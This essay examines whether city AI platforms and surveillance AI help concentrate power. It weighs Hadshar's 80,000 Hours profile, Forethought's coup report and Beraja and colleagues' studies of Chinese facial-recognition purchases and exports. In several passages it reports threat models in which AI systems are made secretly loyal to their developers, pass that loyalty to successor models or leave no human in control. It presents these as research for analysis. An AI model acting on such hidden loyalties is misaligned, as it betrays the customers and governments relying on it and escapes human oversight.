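*Extreme power concentration*, written by Rose Hadshar for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes three processes that could reinforce one another: power grabs, economic forces and interference with people's understanding.

In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize an institution such as a government. A coup normally needs soldiers who will follow orders, and automated weapons could remove that need. Even without AI, a small force can carry out a coup if other units don't intervene. Hadshar gives the example of Dahomey, now Benin, where 60 troops overthrew the president in 1967.

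A city platform could help someone carry out a coup, because a coup can depend on who can move around the capital. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within three hours, 190 legislators had entered the building, some by climbing the fence, and voted to end martial law. The vote needed a majority of all 300 members, so keeping 40 of the 190 away would have defeated it. Someone who could find the legislators' cars on traffic cameras and hold them at red lights might have managed that. But the cameras and lights would have been little use to a president without soldiers or police to send.

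AI could concentrate power economically if a few companies, or one country, grew so rich from it that governments came to depend on them. City platforms are too small a business for that. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) reports 250 deals in which Chinese firms sold surveillance AI abroad between 2008 and 2021. The median price was $22.5 million, though prices were known for only about one deal in 20. At that price, the 250 deals would total $5.6 billion over 14 years, while Walmart has annual revenue of about $680 billion.

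Interference with people's understanding is a closer fit for city platforms. Hadshar worries that people will rely on AI advisers that favour the companies behind them, and that events will move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. A mayor who sees the city mainly through a dashboard already depends on whoever decides what it displays. But residents can check much of what a city platform reports by looking around the city, which they can't do with a military secret.

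Hadshar accepts that even a successful coup would not automatically count as extreme concentration, because no government today makes all the important decisions. Control of a city falls much further short of that threshold. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she added that if AI stopped improving, she would worry about moderate concentration, which has happened before in history, rather than extreme concentration. Her main concern is AI that can do nearly all human work, and software that times traffic lights is far less capable than that.

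*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how citizens could lose influence over their government without anyone planning it. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and make and apply the law. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes need less from their people and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work, the state could live on AI profits in the same way and police its citizens with software. Each step towards this could look sensible because it would save money or help the country keep up with a rival.

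City platforms could weaken part of this dependence. They can reduce the number of officers, dispatchers and clerks whose cooperation a government needs, and they make protests easier to spot. They don't reduce a government's need for its residents' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also think the process could end with no human in control, an outcome that Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration leaves out.

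*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, is about AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. It identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Developers could make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

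The danger of loyal AI staff applies most directly to cities. A president who wanted loyal AI in the ministries would presumably also want it in city halls, where it could replace officials who are slow to carry out orders. But Forethought's most detailed scenarios involve automated armies, and Forethought treats AI in civilian government mostly as a way for a leader to weaken opponents over time.

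The agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems because Hadshar contributed to three of them. She wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, co-wrote Forethought's report, and commented on Stead and Hobbs's framework. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is more independent, but it too is mostly reasoning about AI systems that did not exist when they wrote.

### Orders from the capital

The simplest way to bring many cities under common control is for a national government to give them all orders. China's pandemic controls show how well this can work. Health codes began in Hangzhou in February 2020, other cities copied them within weeks, and local officials used them to carry out national policy for almost three years. When national leaders abandoned that policy in December 2022, cities stopped enforcing it.

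The leaders didn't need a direct connection to any city's platform because they could promote or dismiss the officials who ran it. The party had that power long before City Brain, so the argument still lacks evidence that platforms give the capital something it did not already have.

Hangzhou's shared database lets the mayor check on a bureau without taking its word, and a national version could let a minister check whether a city has obeyed. But the minister would depend on the cities for honest data, just as the mayor depends on the departments. Qingdao's departments sent their city platform late and incomplete records, and a city that wanted to hide something from Beijing could do the same.

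The national government may not need to give orders if local officials already share its goals. The best evidence of this comes from local police purchases of facial-recognition software.

### Facial recognition and protest in Chinese cities

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether local unrest leads Chinese officials to buy AI, and whether the AI then reduces unrest. They matched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition AI, which gave them 28,023 public security contracts. They also counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats in news reports covering 2014 to 2020, and assigned these events and the contracts to prefectures, administrative areas made up of a city and the land around it.

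They found that when unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation, here about 18 events in a quarter), purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations. This was roughly 0.7 more contracts, in prefectures that averaged 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before the unrest.

A third factor, such as a local economic boom, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days with unrest elsewhere in China. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether a protest takes place, and officials can't control the weather. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

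It is hard to tell whether police AI reduces unrest, because the places that buy the most also have the most protests, and a simple comparison could make the AI appear to cause them. The economists instead compared how prefectures responded to weather that favoured unrest. In prefectures with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation improvement in the weather for protesting raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. A stock one standard deviation larger reduced that effect by a quarter, to about 0.69.

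AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made little difference to unrest. This suggests that the reduction came from policing and not from better local government in general. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, but cameras and AI together reduced it more than AI alone.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to about a half. Officials did not control the weather, but they did choose how much AI to buy, so prefectures that bought more may have differed in other ways that the economists could not measure. The count of unrest also depends on what journalists reported. People still protested against Covid controls in several of China's largest cities in November 2022, after years of AI purchases.

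The category of public security buyers includes "smart city" and digital management offices as well as the police, so the results can't show how much an integrated platform adds to what the police could do with their own facial recognition.

Local officials who bought AI for their own reasons probably made China's national regime more secure, according to Beraja and colleagues, who do not claim that the country's stability depends mainly on AI. They also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this from a state that needs fewer people to keep order. But the buyers were local governments, and nothing in the results suggests that they handed control of their systems to Beijing.

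### One supplier in many cities

A company could also gain power across many cities if they used its platform. Cugurullo counted more than twenty cities with Alibaba's City Brain. A firm that could change the software in all of them at once would have influence across more cities than any mayor.

A single firm does not appear to control the Chinese market for police AI. In the 2023 data, 1,095 companies had won at least one public security contract, and they averaged about 26 each. A few firms could still hold a large share of the contracts, however, and a small firm that sells a camera system has much less influence than one that runs a whole platform.

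The route also depends on two conditions that nobody has shown to hold. The supplier would have to keep enough access to operate each city's system after installing it, and survive the government's response when it used that access. In China the second condition looks very hard to meet. Beraja and colleagues write that Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, was "detained for months" after angering the Communist Party. The public saw only that he disappeared from view for about three months after criticising regulators. Either way, it is hard to imagine a company in that position taking over the country's cities.

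A supplier that acted secretly would have a better chance of gaining control of a country. Forethought worries that an AI company could train its systems to serve its chief executive while appearing to serve the customer, and that those systems could pass this loyalty on to the next generation they help build. It recommends that armed forces buy from several providers, but adds that this gives little protection if they all build on AI from the same developer.

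Four rival companies might sell cities four incompatible platforms, but if all four used the same language model, a hidden loyalty or security flaw in the model could affect every city that bought one. Either would matter most if the model could give commands. Hangzhou uses a DeepSeek model mainly for service-counter work, so an attacker who exploited it would gain much less than if it controlled the city's traffic lights.

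Researchers have trained models with hidden goals in experiments, but no company is known to have done so to gain control of a government. For cities, this possibility is more a reason for caution about future agents than a description of current platforms.

### Common data standards

If two cities record the same facts in the same format, someone can search both at once. A national agency trying to trace one person through 300 cities would need 300 translations if each city had its own format, and would have to repair one whenever a city changed its software. With a common standard, it could write a single query.

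China's National Data Administration could bring this about. It opened in October 2023 under the national economic planning agency and is responsible for promoting smart cities and the sharing of public data. In May 2024, it and three other national bodies issued guidance calling for unified standards in city platforms.

Even with a common data format, the national agency would need a connection to each city's records and a legal right to use them, and the records would have to be accurate. Estonia's data exchange has common technical rules, but the body that holds a record still grants or refuses access to it. A common format also doesn't determine who can send commands to a traffic light.

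Zhengzhou's false health codes may show what could happen if those conditions were met. One woman's local code in Qingdao also turned red, and if the two codes were connected, a false record in one city had restricted someone in another. But the Chinese government did not have to wait for city platforms to trace people across the country, because the police ministry had been building national databases since the early 2000s.

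Standards could also protect cities, because a city can replace its supplier more easily if its records are in a format that other companies' software can read. But the same standards may let the national government see more of what the city does. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether the company or the national government is more likely to abuse its position.

### Exports to other countries

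Local purchases in China also affect what other countries can buy. In the 2023 study, companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The economists attribute part of this to the government data, such as street video, that a contract lets a company use to train its software.

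For their export study, Beraja and colleagues started with the sources behind a 2019 Carnegie Endowment report on AI surveillance. They then searched company websites and news coverage, and checked the firms in a financial database for any they had missed. They found 1,636 deals from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. China had 250 and the United States 215. China also had the most smart-city deals, with 158, followed by Germany with 124.

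Because some countries trade more than others, the researchers compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies. China's sales of surveillance AI favoured autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points, a bias that did not appear in its other advanced exports or in American sales of surveillance AI. Chinese aid did not explain this bias.

In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. It was also 4 to 6 points more likely to buy smart-city technology, though the lower figure is close to what chance could produce. Mature democracies did not buy more during unrest.

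Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, those that bought more Chinese AI during periods of high unrest also saw a larger decline in the fairness of their elections. The technology may not have caused the decline. The economists suggest that the purchases and the decline may be "joint outcomes of regimes' move towards greater political control". The same governments also imported more Chinese weapons at those times. Those that bought more American AI during unrest saw a decline of about the same size, though that estimate is less certain. This suggests that the pattern has more to do with the buyers than with anything special about the Chinese product.

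Among these countries, only one of the 21 that had bought more AI than the median during unrest became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that had bought less. With so few countries, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

The data cover deals that companies or journalists made public, including some with private customers, and don't show how the buyers used the technology. More importantly, a sale gives the exporter no authority over the buyer. Rulers who use Chinese software to stay in power can still quarrel with Beijing, so these sales don't put one small group in control unless the supplier or its government can also operate the systems from abroad.

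### Armies, frontier AI and defiant cities

All these routes face the objection that national governments already outrank cities. A president who controls the army can gain control of a city's platform by replacing the mayor, but the platform doesn't give the mayor a way to take over the army. Whoever wins a struggle for a country is therefore more likely to gain the platform as a result of winning than to win because of it.

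Yoon's attempt at martial law supports this. Legislators, police and soldiers decided the result, and some of the soldiers showed little enthusiasm for their orders. An automated army would have affected the result much more than an automated traffic system would have.

Control of the most capable AI, often called frontier AI, may also matter more than control of city platforms. If one company or government had systems far better than everyone else's at hacking and planning, it could probably break into city platforms and much better-protected targets. The resources for building such systems are also more concentrated than the market for city software. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and that one Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

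Cities can also resist a national government, and a good platform might help them. City officials with their own sensors can contradict the national government about air pollution or the size of a demonstration. They can also keep hospitals and buses running during a dispute without national help. In that case, integrating a city's services would concentrate power within the city but make the country harder to control.

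Whether a city's platform could help it resist the national government depends on whether the city's leaders owe their jobs to the capital. Hangzhou's leaders do, so its platform is unlikely to help the city resist. American cities are in a stronger position to do so. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that the national government cannot order local police to carry out a national programme, so a mayor who disagrees with Washington can keep the city's officers out of it.

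Shared data could weaken even that protection. If national agents can log in to a city's number-plate cameras, they need much less help from local officers, so the city's right to refuse that help matters less. A mayor who wants to stay independent would have to control access to the city's systems as well as the work of its officers.

Turkey shows how far a national government may go to stop a powerful mayor. Ekrem İmamoğlu used his position as mayor of Istanbul, the country's largest city, to become President Erdoğan's leading rival. In March 2025 the authorities jailed him on corruption charges, which he denies. His office gave him no command over the police, who answer to the national government.

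### Sufficient, contributing or only a symptom

People who link city platforms to extreme concentration may mean one of three things, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Claim | Where platforms spread | If a city removes its platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms are sufficient for extreme concentration | Whoever runs them becomes impossible to remove, even if voters, courts and the army were independent before | That group loses its hold |
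| Platforms contribute to it | Rulers who already have soldiers and money meet less resistance than similar rulers without platforms | Control becomes weaker or more expensive, but survives |
| Platforms are a symptom of it | Rulers who are already tightening control buy them, along with other tools | Little changes, because the rulers use something else |

India's experience counts against the claim that controlling city platforms is enough to control a country. The government had spent almost nine years promoting command centres and other smart-city projects in 100 cities when voters took away the ruling party's parliamentary majority in 2024. This is weak evidence, since many of those centres may have controlled very little. But none of the four routes has produced a case in which control of city platforms preceded control of a country.

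The export study best fits the idea that platforms are a symptom of concentrated power. Governments bought surveillance AI when they faced unrest, at about the same time as they bought weapons and made elections less fair. But if platforms were only a symptom, they should have no effect of their own, and the 2023 study found that police AI in China did reduce unrest. A ruler may well buy a tool because they already hold power and then use it to strengthen their control, so the same purchase can both result from concentrated power and add to it.

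Neither study isolates the effect of connecting city services on one platform. A better test would compare cities under the same national rulers, with similar police forces and the same cameras and facial-recognition software, where only some had connected those systems to traffic, electricity and emergency services. If unrest fell more in the connected cities, connecting the services would have had an effect of its own, whereas an equal fall would mean the police software explained the whole effect.
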